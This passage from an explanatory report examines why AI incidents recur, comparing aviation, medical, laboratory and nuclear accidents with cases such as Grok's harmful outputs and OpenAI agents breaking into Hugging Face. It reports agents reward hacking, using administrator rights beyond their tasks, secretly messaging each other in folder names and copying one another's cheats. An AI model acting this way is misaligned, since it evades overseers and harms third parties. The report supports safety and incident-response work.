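The formula assumes constant use, but use of AI agents is growing. Suppose that after the first incident a developer makes a fix that removes 80% of the risk per unit of use. One-fifth of the risk per unit remains, so total risk returns to its earlier level once use has grown fivefold. If use doubles every year, this takes 2.3 years. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in November 2026 that capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. If use grew at that pace, total risk would return to its earlier level in about one year.

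Growth in use also changes the forecast after a first event. The same formula works if *T* and *t* measure the amount of use instead of years. If use doubles every year, the coming year will have 8/7 as much use as the previous three years combined. The chance of a second event within the year is then 8/15, or 53%, instead of the 25% expected with constant use. The table applies the same method to other cases, with a first event after three years and the 1/*r* prior.

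| Growth in use | Chance of another event within a year, no fix | With a fix that removes 80% of the risk per unit of use |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 6% |
| Doubles every year | 53% | 19% |
| Grows 4.6-fold every year | 78% | 42% |

A second event is more likely with a very good fix and the fastest growth than with no fix and no growth. The fix is still well worth making, since it cuts the chance from 78% to 42% at that growth rate. But a developer that announces the problem is largely solved after an 80% improvement may be wrong within a year.

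The 4.6-fold figure is only a proxy for exposure. It describes what the world's AI chips could run, and some of those chips may be idle or doing other work. An hour of agent activity in a sealed test environment carries much less risk than an hour with access to a company's bank account. Exposure to a particular failure could therefore grow faster or more slowly than capacity. Epoch AI also expects capacity growth to slow.

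The calculation is also optimistic in assuming that the fix reaches every copy of the system. If half of all use is at companies that never install it, a fix that removes 80% of the risk where it is installed removes only 40% of the total. If use doubles every year, that growth would then cancel the benefit in about nine months.

### When one incident leads to another

One incident can raise the chance of the next, although the arithmetic so far has assumed that incidents are independent. An intruder may leave behind stolen passwords that somebody else later uses. Similarly, in July 2026 an OpenAI agent took over a server using keys left by earlier agents. People may also learn a method from news coverage that they would not have thought of themselves, and agents can imitate each other's cheating.

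Statisticians call this a self-exciting process, and often use it to model earthquakes and their aftershocks. Each event raises the rate of further events, and the effect fades over time. If each incident triggers half a further incident on average, one original incident leads to an average total of two, counting the original (1 + ½ + ¼ and so on). If each triggers 0.9, the average total is ten. A small reduction in how easily one incident triggers the next can therefore prevent many incidents, if it is made quickly.

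A shared cause can produce a series of incidents that looks as if each triggered the next, even though none affected another. In the earlier example, the law firm would have lost its archive even if the hospital's agent had never deleted a file. Changing stolen passwords or keeping a method secret can interrupt a chain of triggered incidents, but neither would have prevented the law firm's loss.

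A first incident can also raise a forecast even when the agents are no more dangerous than before. Suppose an observer uses the flat prior and has seen three years without an incident. The formula gives a 25% chance of an incident in the coming year on the day before the first one, and 44% on the day after. The forecast rises because the observer has learned that the rate is probably higher than it had seemed.

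The public record doesn't reliably show which of these is happening. Abraham and colleagues found that self-driving incidents recorded in the AI Incident Database rose sharply after fatal crashes involving Tesla in 2016 and Uber in 2018, then returned to normal within six to 12 months. The rises are more likely to reflect extra press coverage than real clustering, given how poorly the database matches California's collision reports. In Uber's case, the real risk fell for a time because the company immediately suspended all its self-driving operations. The gap of only days between similar flaws in AI tools, in *X.js*, is also ambiguous, since one advisory may lead researchers to look harder at the same package.

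Timing can partly distinguish triggered incidents from those with a shared cause. Triggered incidents should become rarer as passwords expire and attention fades, while a shared cause persists until somebody removes it. A month without another incident is therefore some reassurance that the first won't trigger a second, but very little that a shared cause is gone. If the underlying rate is one incident every three years, 97% of months will pass without one even if nobody has fixed anything.

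## How often have serious accidents recurred in other fields?

Airlines, hospitals, laboratories and nuclear plants have had far longer than AI developers to learn what happens after a serious accident. In several famous cases, an organisation knew about a first accident and then had a second. These cases show how accidents recur, but they are famous because of the second accident, so they don't show how often that happens.

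The table gives the dates of four well-documented cases, and the organisations that could have stopped operations in the meantime.

| Case | First event | Later events | Interval | Who could have stopped operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing 737 MAX | 29 October 2018 | 10 March 2019 | 132 days | National regulators, Boeing, airlines |
| Therac-25 radiotherapy machine | 3 June 1985 | Five more overdoses, the first on 26 July 1985 | 53 days to the second | The manufacturer, hospitals, US and Canadian regulators |
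| SARS laboratory infections | Singapore, 2003 | Taiwan, December 2003; Beijing, from February 2004 | About two months from Taiwan to Beijing | Each laboratory and its own government |
| Space Shuttle | 28 January 1986 | 1 February 2003 | 17 years | NASA |

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had software called MCAS that pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor showed it pointing too high. In October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered the software repeatedly on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, and all 189 people on board died. An Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in much the same way the following March, killing 157.

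The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) knew a lot about the fault before the second crash. On 7 November it issued an emergency directive to remind pilots how to respond if the aircraft's trim (the setting that holds the nose up or down) ran away. The FAA had already decided that Boeing would have to redesign the MCAS software, but it did not mention MCAS in the directive. Most pilots learned that MCAS existed from a message Boeing sent to airlines three days later.

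On 3 December, FAA staff estimated that without a redesign, the fleet would have more than 15 further fatal crashes over 30 years, killing over 2,900 people. The figures come from *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. The estimate assumed that the fleet would grow to 4,800 aircraft and that 99 pilots in 100 would respond correctly to the fault. In 2012, one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator, long enough to lose a real aircraft. In its guidance, the FAA expects a response in four seconds. The staff found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA about this test.

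The aircraft kept flying because the FAA expected a fix by July 2019 and trusted pilots to cope until then. Aerospace America reported that Steve Dickson, who became the agency's head after the crashes, defended the decision in Congress by saying the November directive had seemed to be enough. Boeing told a pilots' union in late November that the fix might take about six weeks. In February, FAA officials described the Lion Air crash to the committee's leaders as a "one-off".

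The FAA's estimate may have looked less alarming over a few months than over 30 years. If the 15 crashes were spread evenly over the life of the planned fleet, the chance of one between early December and July would be only 2% to 3%, because few of the aircraft were flying yet. But the MAX had already crashed once in its first 17 months of service. If deliveries were steady, the single-event formula with the 1/*r* prior gives a chance slightly above 50% for the same period. That is probably too high, since it ignores the new warning to pilots and everything engineers knew about the aircraft. However, the 2% to 3% figure depended on an assumption about pilots that Boeing's test had cast doubt on.

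Without grounding the existing aircraft, the FAA could have stopped airlines from putting new ones into service. Instead, Boeing delivered nearly 150 more between the crashes, which increased the fleet by about 60% before anyone had corrected the fault.

China, Britain, Germany and several other countries grounded the MAX within two days of the second crash. The FAA waited until the third day, when Boeing showed it that the two flights had followed similar paths and that wreckage from Ethiopia was consistent with MCAS having been active. The US transport department's inspector general later found that the agency's response to the crashes was in line with its own risk assessment process, according to HSToday, which raises doubts about the process itself. A separate review by the National Academy of Sciences found that the FAA had only one recognised expert in the method behind the December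 estimate, according to Inquirer News' *Independent review urges updates to FAA risk reports* (2022).

### The Therac-25

Regulators quickly identified the faulty system in the 737 MAX, but the maker of the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine, repeatedly identified the wrong fault or denied that there was one. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the eleven machines in use in the US and Canada gave six patients massive overdoses, causing deaths and serious injuries.

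Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, reconstructed what the manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), knew at each stage. After the first overdose, in Georgia, a hospital physicist asked whether the Therac-25 could deliver its beam without spreading it out. AECL's engineers replied three days later that it could not. After the second overdose, in Ontario, they blamed a small switch, modified it, and told users in September 1985 that the machine was safer. But in November, Canada's radiation regulator asked for software changes and additional hardware interlocks, which are physical devices that block the beam if the machine is set up wrongly.

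A patient in Yakima, Washington, received an overdose in December. The clinic wrote to AECL, which replied on 24 February 1986 that an overdose was impossible and that there had been no other incidents. AECL already knew about the Ontario case, and the patient in Georgia had sued the company. Less than four weeks later, a machine in Tyler, Texas, gave another overdose. AECL suggested an electrical problem. The hospital found none and put the machine back into service on 7 April. Four days later, the machine overdosed a second patient.

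The second accident in Tyler led to the discovery of a software error. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) declared the Therac-25 defective on 2 May 1986 and asked for a plan to correct it, but hospitals went on using the machines while AECL revised the plan. The sixth overdose came in January 1987, again in Yakima. The FDA and its Canadian counterpart did not have AECL tell hospitals to stop using the machine for routine treatment until February. The delay is easier to defend than it looks because the machine also treated people with cancer, and Leveson and Turner concede there is no simple answer to when a regulator should withdraw a device that also saves lives. But the FDA knew about a pattern of overdoses by May 1986 and could have restricted the machine to urgent cases then, nine months earlier than it did.

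In 1983, before most users had the Therac-25, AECL's safety analysis put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at one in 100 billion, but the analysis left out programming errors. The older Therac-20 contained the software error behind the Tyler accidents but injured nobody because it had hardware interlocks. This comparison is not a controlled experiment, but it strongly suggests that hardware interlocks could have prevented the Tyler overdoses even if nobody had found the error. Leveson and Turner conclude that fixing each software flaw as it was discovered did not make the Therac-25 safe.

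### SARS laboratories and the Space Shuttle

No single organisation was responsible for the SARS virus, whereas the Therac-25's manufacturer could have warned every user. The World Health Organization (WHO) announced the end of the SARS epidemic on 5 July 2003, after 774 deaths. Within ten months, researchers in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing had caught the virus in laboratories. *Laboratory Diagnosis of Four Recent Sporadic Cases of Community-acquired SARS* reports 13 laboratory-linked infections after the epidemic, six in laboratory workers and seven in their contacts.

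The Taiwanese researcher found a leaking waste bag while hurrying to leave for a conference, and cleaned up without proper protective equipment. WHO investigators found that staff at the laboratory worked 12- to 14-hour shifts and had no procedure for reporting incidents, according to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*. In Beijing, infection spread from a graduate student to a nurse and then to others, and one person died. Health officials learned of that outbreak in April 2004 and found two more cases from February when they investigated.

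By February, any laboratory director who followed the news could have known that staff at other laboratories had been infected at work. But closing the laboratory in Singapore could not have protected anyone in Beijing, and WHO could only investigate and advise. *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* records that four of the six infected workers came from the same Beijing laboratory. The hazard therefore recurred both at new institutions and within one that had already failed. Recognising the February cases at once might have prevented the repeat at the Beijing laboratory.

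The two Space Shuttle losses were 17 years apart and had different physical causes. Challenger broke apart shortly after launch in 1986 because a seal in one of its booster rockets failed. Columbia broke apart on its return to Earth in 2003 because insulating foam had damaged its wing during launch. In both cases, NASA had seen the problem on earlier flights and had come to accept it. NASA had full control of the fleet and could have stopped flights at any time.

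The board that investigated the Columbia accident argued that its organisational causes repeated those of the Challenger accident. NASA had again worried too little about equipment that did not perform as expected and had again flown under schedule pressure, with a safety programme that did not raise concerns. The board described how this happened in two slightly different ways. In a passage quoted by the Center for Public Integrity, it wrote that the practices of 1986 "had returned" by 2003. In another, quoted in The Vindicator's *NASA culture at fault*, it wrote that flawed practices had "continued for 20 years". The difference matters because reforms that worked at first and then wore off need regular renewal, while reforms that never took hold need to be replaced.

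NASA officials objected to the comparison with Challenger, saying that even junior staff could now raise safety concerns and halt a launch, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Investigators find ‘echoes’ of previous shuttle disaster*. The board's case is still convincing, because a right to object helps little if managers have stopped treating foam damage as a safety concern. But the board was looking for causes after a disaster. NASA flew 87 shuttle missions between the two losses, and an inquiry after any of them might have found many of the same practices. Such practices can make another accident more likely, but they can't be used to predict when it will happen.

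### What the longer records show

Successful prevention is harder to see than a repeat. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737-9 MAX shortly after take-off. The next day the FAA grounded aircraft with that type of panel and required each one to be inspected before it returned to service, according to the US Department of Transportation. Nobody can know whether the inspections prevented a second blowout. A list of famous repeats leaves out cases like this, so it makes second accidents look more likely than they are.

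Airlines have the most encouraging long-term record. Fatal accidents per flight have fallen steeply since the 1960s, even as traffic has grown enormously. Investigators' findings from one crash have often led to changes across the industry, but better engines, navigation and training have also contributed, so the fall does not show how much airlines learned from accidents. A falling overall rate can also hide repeats of a particular fault. Flawed rudder controls on older 737s caused two fatal crashes in the US in the 1990s, and in 2002 the FAA ordered the controls replaced on all affected aircraft, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Aviation Administration Oversight of Boeing*.

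Rocket launches offer a more direct test of learning. Madsen and Desai (2010) compared how past successes and failures affected later results at organisations that launch rockets into orbit. They found that organisations learned more from failures than from successes, and that the lessons from failures faded more slowly. One reason to expect learning in this industry is that a failed launch is hard to hide (University of Colorado Denver, *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success*, 2010).

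However, the statistical method common in such studies can find learning where there is none. It predicts each result from the numbers of earlier successes and failures. Suppose every launch has the same 1% chance of failure, so nobody is learning. If a researcher groups the launches by the number of earlier failures, each group except possibly the last is a run of successes that ends in one failure. The failure always comes when the group's count of successes is highest, so the model estimates that past successes raise the chance of failure. To compensate, it estimates that past failures lower that chance, which looks like learning.

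*The Empirics of Learning from Failure* tested the usual method on random data containing no learning. The method produced statistically significant results far more often than the 5% expected by chance. The paper then used a different method to study how the outcome of one liver transplant affected the next few. It found no direct evidence of learning from failure, and in some versions of the analysis a failed transplant was associated with a higher chance of another failure. The paper lists Madsen and Desai among the studies that use the common method, but it does not reanalyse their launch data. Their conclusion may still be right, but their study is weaker evidence for it than it first appears.

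Nuclear power has a better measure of exposure, because the number of operating reactors is public. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2015) estimates the cost of 174 nuclear accidents from 1946 to 2014. The rate of accidents costing more than $20 million fell from the 1970s and dropped significantly around the time of the Chernobyl disaster in 1986. It then levelled off at 0.002 to 0.003 accidents per reactor per year, or about one a year worldwide.

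*Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) reports an average of 0.55 nuclear incidents a year before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, 3.6 a year between that accident and Chernobyl, and slightly more than two a year after Chernobyl. These counts are not adjusted for the number of reactors, which was growing quickly when incidents rose after Three Mile Island.

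The severity of accidents changed too. Three Mile Island led to new emergency instructions, control-room simulators for individual plants and more detailed models of how each plant might fail. The median cost of an accident above the $20 million threshold was $283 million before 1980 and $77 million afterwards. The largest accidents, however, became more extreme relative to the typical one. Wheatley and colleagues describe accidents since 1980 with a Pareto distribution, in which the chance that an accident above the threshold costs more than *x* million dollars is (*x*/20)^(−0.55). According to this formula:

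- 28% of such accidents cost more than $200 million,
- 8% cost more than $2 billion, and
- 2% cost more than $20 billion.

Accidents that cost ten times as much are less than four times rarer, so a few disasters account for most of the damage. The Fukushima accident in 2011 accounted for nearly 60% of the total cost of all 174 accidents. An industry can therefore go years with fewer and milder accidents and still face most of its expected losses. The evidence for the change around 1980 is limited, since it rests on 44 accidents before that year and 59 after. Better reporting of small accidents would also lower the median cost, even if reactors were no safer.

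None of these studies reports what share of first accidents were followed by a second. They show that accident rates can fall far over decades, but they are much less clear about how much of the fall came from learning, or whether the worst accidents also became rarer.

### Conditions for prevention, and how AI compares

The clearest difference between success and failure in these cases is whether somebody stopped operations before finding a complete fix. The 737 MAX did not crash again while regulators kept it on the ground. AI developers are in a good position to do the same with models that run on their own computers, since they can cut off access far faster than an airline can recall an aircraft. But having the authority to stop is not enough. The FAA, AECL and NASA all had it, and accidents still recurred. OpenAI also had it on 27 June 2026, when its staff let a hacking test continue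 after an alert. The situation with open-weight models is closer to that of the SARS laboratories, where each operator could stop only its own work.

Protection is also more reliable when it does not depend on finding the cause. For AI agents, the nearest equivalent to the Therac-20's interlocks is a block on the test system's internet access that the agent cannot control. This would have kept OpenAI's agents from reaching Hugging Face. It is less useful for commercial agents that need the internet for their work, but limits on payments or deletions can still act as partial interlocks.

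Early detection is harder for AI than for airlines or rocket companies. A crash is obvious within minutes, whereas the maker of the Therac-25 could deny overdoses for months and the first Beijing infections went unnoticed. Many AI incidents are also hard to notice, such as the false police tip that sat undetected in Anthropic's logs. But such logs often record an agent's commands and written reasoning in more detail than investigators have after an accident involving people. A developer that searches them promptly could find a fault when it has caused only a near miss.

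Rapid growth may be AI's biggest disadvantage. The number of nuclear reactors levelled off around 1990, so operators could apply what they had learned to a fairly stable set of plants. The 737 MAX fleet grew fast enough between the crashes to increase the risk considerably. Capacity to run AI agents is growing even faster, and developers replace their models every few months. A lesson from one model may therefore be out of date before a developer has finished testing the fix.

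## Why does a known failure come back?

Frequent model replacement is only one reason a failure can return after a developer tries to fix it. In several recent cases, the developer changed what had triggered the failure but left the underlying cause in place. Staff can also get used to warnings, and agents can copy each other's cheating.

### Repairs that remove only the trigger

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI that answers questions publicly on Musk's social network, X. Its behaviour depends heavily on its system prompt, the instructions given to the model before each conversation. In February 2025, users found that the prompt included an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation, and xAI blamed an employee. On 14 May, Grok began answering questions about baseball and video games with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa.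 Newsday (2025) reported that xAI again blamed an employee, citing an "unauthorized modification" of the prompt. The company promised to publish Grok's prompts and add checks so that employees could not change them without review.

In July, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". This time xAI blamed an update that had accidentally restored old instructions, including one telling Grok not to be afraid to offend "people who are politically correct". The update was live for 16 hours. xAI then removed the old code and "refactored the entire system", according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025).

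xAI's May fix was meant to stop employees from changing the prompt without approval. The company did not suggest that anyone had bypassed review in July, so the new checks either did not cover the update or let it through. xAI tried removing parts of the prompt to find the instructions responsible, and it could have run similar tests before releasing the update.

*Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) points to Grok's training and instructions as a broader cause. xAI had trained Grok partly on X posts, and just before the Hitler posts it had added a line to the published prompt telling Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Outsiders could see this change because the prompt was public, but they had no power to stop it.

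The most harmful episode began in late December 2025, when X added a button for editing images with Grok. People used it to undress women and children in photographs (Fatimah, 2026, *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*). *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports that users created and spread at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. Harm on this scale probably makes the episode a serious incident by the OECD's definition.

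xAI gave hardly any explanation. Grok's account mentioned "lapses in safeguards", but Grok had written its apology at a user's request, and the company itself stayed silent for days, according to Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* (2026).

X announced restrictions on 14 January, according to Kapoor's *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (2026). The restrictions stopped Grok from posting sexualised images publicly on X, but the separate Grok chatbot still made them. Reuters reporters gave the chatbot photographs of themselves and each other, and told it that the people shown had not consented. It produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 requests in mid-January and 29 of 43 later that month, according to the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*. The fall from 82% to 67% could be due to chance. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok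 Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that an investigation had found such images still on Grok's platform.

xAI released three changes to the public, involving an employee's edit, old code and a new button, and harmful output followed each one within hours or days. This suggests the company was not testing changes well enough before release. It has published too little to confirm this, and the incidents could be unrelated faults in a product that changes often.

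### Training that rewards the behaviour

OpenAI repaired its package server in July 2026, but the repair also left a cause in place. Training had rewarded agents for finding unintended ways to complete tasks. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a grader scores the result, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the grader checks only the result, a successful cheat earns the same reward as honest work.

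OpenAI searched old training records and found examples of agents being rewarded after they got around a task's limits. One agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a flaw that gave it access to the original and copied the code. Another had to make a post on a test social network show a particular update time, but the site had no way to set one. The agent discovered that its browser had administrator rights, used them to take control of the machine and changed the time.

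The second agent cheated on a task that it could not complete as intended. OpenAI tries to repair such tasks, but says that faults are hard to eliminate in training on this scale. Agents probed systems outside their tasks more often over the course of one of the training runs behind the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly constant, but serious forms, such as sharing data, became much more common.

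These trends suggest that the rewards were teaching the behaviour, but they do not prove it. A stronger test would be to repeat the training without those rewards and compare the two models. OpenAI says only that the rewards may have contributed.

Good instructions can suppress a habit without removing it. In OpenAI's tests after the break-in, agents were over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. This greatly benefits customers, but it does not help when a developer runs the model without that setup, as OpenAI did in July. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, called it a "losing battle" to secure only the test environments, because agents with the same motives will be much more capable in six months. OpenAI is now expanding its use of graders that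 reward agents for reporting a broken task or stopping safely.

### Staff who get used to anomalies

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan used the term "normalization of deviance" for the gradual acceptance of warning signs as normal. NASA engineers had found damage to the seals in a Space Shuttle booster joint as early as 1981. They analysed it, decided the joint still had a safety margin, and classed the damage as an acceptable risk. Each safe flight made further damage easier to accept. Vaughan found that the people involved had largely followed NASA's rules, so stricter enforcement of those rules would not have prevented the Challenger accident.

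A run of safe outcomes is weaker evidence than it may seem. If a fault destroys one flight in 25 on average, there is still a 38% chance that 24 flights in a row will return safely.

OpenAI's staff may have become similarly used to agents cheating by 27 June 2026, when they let a hacking test continue after an alert, but one decision is not enough to show that standards had slipped over time. Another of Vaughan's ideas, "structural secrecy", fits the evidence better. Divisions within an organisation can keep people from learning what their colleagues know, as happened with the message board that one OpenAI team saw in May.

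A known failure can come back because staff no longer find the warning alarming, in which case they may need an outsider to challenge their judgement. It can also come back because the warning never reached them, and fixing that requires better internal reporting.

### New models and shared tools

A developer that corrects one model may have to make the same correction to the next. The new model may start from a version that predates the correction, or it may learn the same behaviour from the same training tasks. Czopek expected a similar problem at xAI, which replaced Grok 3 with Grok 4 the day after the Hitler posts without changing the likely causes.

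There are few clear cases of a new model undoing a correction. The closest is at OpenAI, which trained a model while the first message board was in use. After the July repair, agents running that model rebuilt the board, putting their messages in folder names instead of files. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped training and running the model and others derived from it.

Developers that use the same tools can have the same weaknesses. Other companies running the same version of JFrog's package server software as OpenAI would have had the same flaws in their systems. ExploitGym, the hacking test OpenAI was running, is also available to other developers, and its creators say some of its tasks may be impossible. Any developer that runs the full test may be giving its agents the same reason to cheat.

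It is harder to tell whether similar training methods have the same effect. Axios reported that in the weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic and Meta both said their models had hacked real systems during pre-release testing. The failures may have a common cause, or the companies may have made similar mistakes independently. But some weaknesses are clearly not universal. When Reuters gave ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama the same requests it had given Grok, all three refused every one.

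### Agents that copy each other

Cheating can also spread between agents without any further training. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, with the design and analysis of each experiment fixed in advance. The agents worked on programming problems in which one test was wrong, so correct code could not pass every test. They were instructed not to tailor code to the tests and to report any task they could not complete.

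When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read their teammates' earlier code, labelled "accepted" or "rejected". Of the agents that saw cheating code labelled "accepted", 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Imitation explains only part of the difference between 7% and 94%. The team instructions also explained that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, and 33% of team members cheated before they had seen anyone else's work. In a later experiment that varied how many accepted cheats agents could see, seeing just one raised the rate of cheating from 44% to 96%.

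Rejecting a cheat gave only partial protection. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents who then saw a rejected cheat also cheated. Despite the "rejected" label, they could see from the code how to pass the faulty test. Warnings from honest agents worked much better if they came early. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat they had seen was unlabelled, but 82% did if it was labelled "accepted".

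Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each network. Each agent could see the unlabelled code of six neighbours. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When honest agents posted warnings, 12% of agents were cheating after three rounds, compared with 30% when honest agents stayed silent.

The 94% figure and the network results come from one model, GPT-5.6 Luna. One accepted cheat had a smaller effect on GPT-5.6 Terra, raising its cheating rate from 17% to 58%, and Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. All the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat.

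The Hugging Face break-in offers some evidence from outside these experiments. Wijk and colleagues found that over 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack quickly joined the attack. These agents were already using a board devoted largely to cheating, so other agents might be less willing to join. OpenAI describes one agent that paused because the attack seemed unauthorised, then continued when another agent posted "GO". A few agents refused to take part.

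Vaid's most useful finding for preventing repeats is how much the habit of cheating carried over to new problems. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat earlier in the same conversation cheated on a second problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had not. But when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%. In the networks, every agent followed the rule on the second problem.

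The imitation therefore seems to depend mostly on what agents have recently read, so clearing shared files and starting new conversations should help. These steps were not enough at OpenAI, probably because training had already reinforced the habit of contacting other agents.

### Are some accidents unavoidable?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that removing known causes can never make some systems fully safe. His argument rests on two properties:

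- **Complexity:** parts of the system affect each other in ways that its designers did not foresee and its operators cannot easily see.
- **Tight coupling:** one failure leads to the next too quickly for anyone to intervene.

In a system with both properties, small failures will eventually combine into an accident. At Three Mile Island, a valve stuck open while a control-room light suggested it had closed, and operators cut back the cooling water the reactor needed. Safety devices can make the problem worse by adding parts that interact in new ways. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they follow from the nature of the system, even if they are rare. Wei and Heim apply his theory to general-purpose AI, where it implies that severe incidents are inevitable over time.

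Perrow had argued that tight coupling requires strict central control while complexity requires local judgement, and that no organisation can fully provide both. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, responded by studying "high-reliability organisations", which operate hazardous systems, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, with very few accidents. They found that carrier crews came close to providing both. The crews followed a strict hierarchy in routine work, but in an emergency the people who knew most about the problem made the decisions, and even junior sailors could stop a landing. The crews also trained constantly and treated small errors as signs of larger problems.

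In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan used near misses with US nuclear weapons to compare the two theories, and found more support for Perrow's. The Berkeley findings may also be hard to apply to AI, because carrier crews can spend years practising with equipment that changes slowly, while AI developers work with systems that change quickly.

Most repeat AI incidents so far cannot be excused as normal accidents in Perrow's sense. The Hugging Face break-in in July arose from a combination of impossible tasks, a shared server and forbidden internet access. OpenAI calls this a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", but it should have expected the combination because the same three conditions had already come together in May. Grok's failures would have taken even less foresight to prevent, since xAI could have tried each change on likely requests before releasing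 it.

### What a developer can fix alone

A developer can remove most of these causes by itself in models that it runs on its own computers. It can test changes to prompts, correct faulty graders, repeat old tests on new models and control what its agents read from each other. The main obstacle is that this work can delay new models. After the break-in, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. A competitor that skips this work may gain an advantage. This is a good argument for Cotra's proposal of common rules, enforced "uniformly and fairly".

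Some developers may also leave in place a cause of failure that they could remove. The European Commission opened an investigation into X over the Grok images in January 2026. Vergnolle uses the case to ask whether Europe needs more AI rules or better enforcement of those it has.

Developers need outside help to correct judgements that their staff have come to see as normal. They also depend on others to repair shared tools. JFrog can fix its software, but each customer has to install the fix. The creators of a benchmark are best placed to remove its impossible tasks. Imitation among agents is hardest to control in public places. OpenAI can erase a message board on its own server, but any company's agents can read the cheating tips that OpenAI's agents leave on a public wiki until somebody deletes them.

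## What should happen in the first hours and days?

Removing the cause of an AI failure can take months, and an agent can do a lot of damage in the meantime. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents spread through Hugging Face's systems in less than 13 hours. Responders therefore have to stop the harm before they fully understand it.

Cybersecurity teams handle incidents with a routine that runs from preparation through detection, triage (deciding how serious an event is), containment, removal of the cause and recovery to a final review. Hengesbaugh (2026) writes in *Thought for the week* that many organisations have tested their plans for ransomware and stolen data, but few have updated them for AI incidents. NIST held a workshop on the problem in May 2026 with more than 400 participants. Its list of future work includes revising its guidelines on cybersecurity incidents and clarifying which tasks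 belong to a model's developer, to the companies that deploy it and to its users.

### Preparation

The developer's engineers and security staff do most of the preparation. In their *Key Practices* of October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA advise them to give each agent only the access its task requires, and to let it connect only to approved addresses through a monitored gateway. Where possible, agents should run on machines that are discarded after one use, so that there is nowhere to store messages for later runs. By contrast, many separate runs shared OpenAI's package server for weeks. The drawback of single-use machines is that setting one up for every run takes time and computing power.

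The agencies also want developers to decide in advance how they will respond to particular events, and to build systems that enforce those decisions automatically. This includes a "shut down policy" for when a test or model has to go offline, according to Johnson's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026). Such a policy is most useful when senior staff are away. The alert about OpenAI's agents came on Saturday 27 June, and the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. They would not have had to make that judgement if a written rule had required any test to stop when its agents were secretly exchanging messages.

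### Detection and triage

Detection is probably the weakest step in AI incident response. Johnson reports that many researchers at frontier developers think it possible that agents escaped from test environments hundreds or even thousands of times in the summer of 2026. METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that developers rely almost entirely on AI systems to monitor agents in testing, because there is too much data for people to review. The agencies caution against relying on AI monitors alone.

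Staff may receive too many alerts to halt all testing for each one. Suppose a developer runs a million agent tasks a day and ten go seriously wrong. Its monitor catches all ten, but also flags one harmless task in a thousand. Staff then receive about 1,010 alerts a day, of which only 1% are real. They can instead set the system to pause each flagged agent automatically until a person has reviewed the alert.

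Pausing a whole test is worthwhile if the probability that the alert is real, multiplied by the harm the pause would prevent, exceeds the cost of the pause. If a day's pause costs $100,000 and could prevent $10 million of harm, it breaks even at a 1% chance that the alert is real. OpenAI's responders had much better evidence than that on 27 June, since they had already found agents exchanging messages and moving through the network.

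Triage also depends on what counts as an incident. Under the agencies' definition, an agent that significantly breaches its limits has caused a control incident even if the breach affects nobody outside the company. A press release from the NSA (2026) describes control incidents more narrowly, as actions with "real-world impacts". A team using the narrower wording could have dismissed the message board that OpenAI's agents set up in May, so the broader definition is better for triage. The agencies list a severity scale as future work. Until they agree on one, each developer has to write its own, and two companies may rate the same event differently.

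### Containment and what it costs customers

A developer that runs a model on its own computers can contain an incident without switching everything off. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) described such measures in *Deployment Corrections*, a framework for dealing with dangers that appear after a model's release. The table groups the main options.

| Correction | Best suited to | Cost to customers |
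|---|---|---|
| Restrict users | Harm that comes from a few accounts | Innocent users lose access if the developer picks the wrong accounts |
| Limit functions | Harm that depends on one function, such as payments or web access | Products that rely on the function stop working |
| Return to an earlier model | A fault that is new in the latest model | Lower quality, and work to adapt products again |
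| Withdraw the model | A fault that affects most uses, or that nobody can locate | The service stops |

Blocking accounts works best against deliberate misuse, although a determined user may open another account. It does little about a fault in the model itself, because the same fault could affect any other customer's agent.

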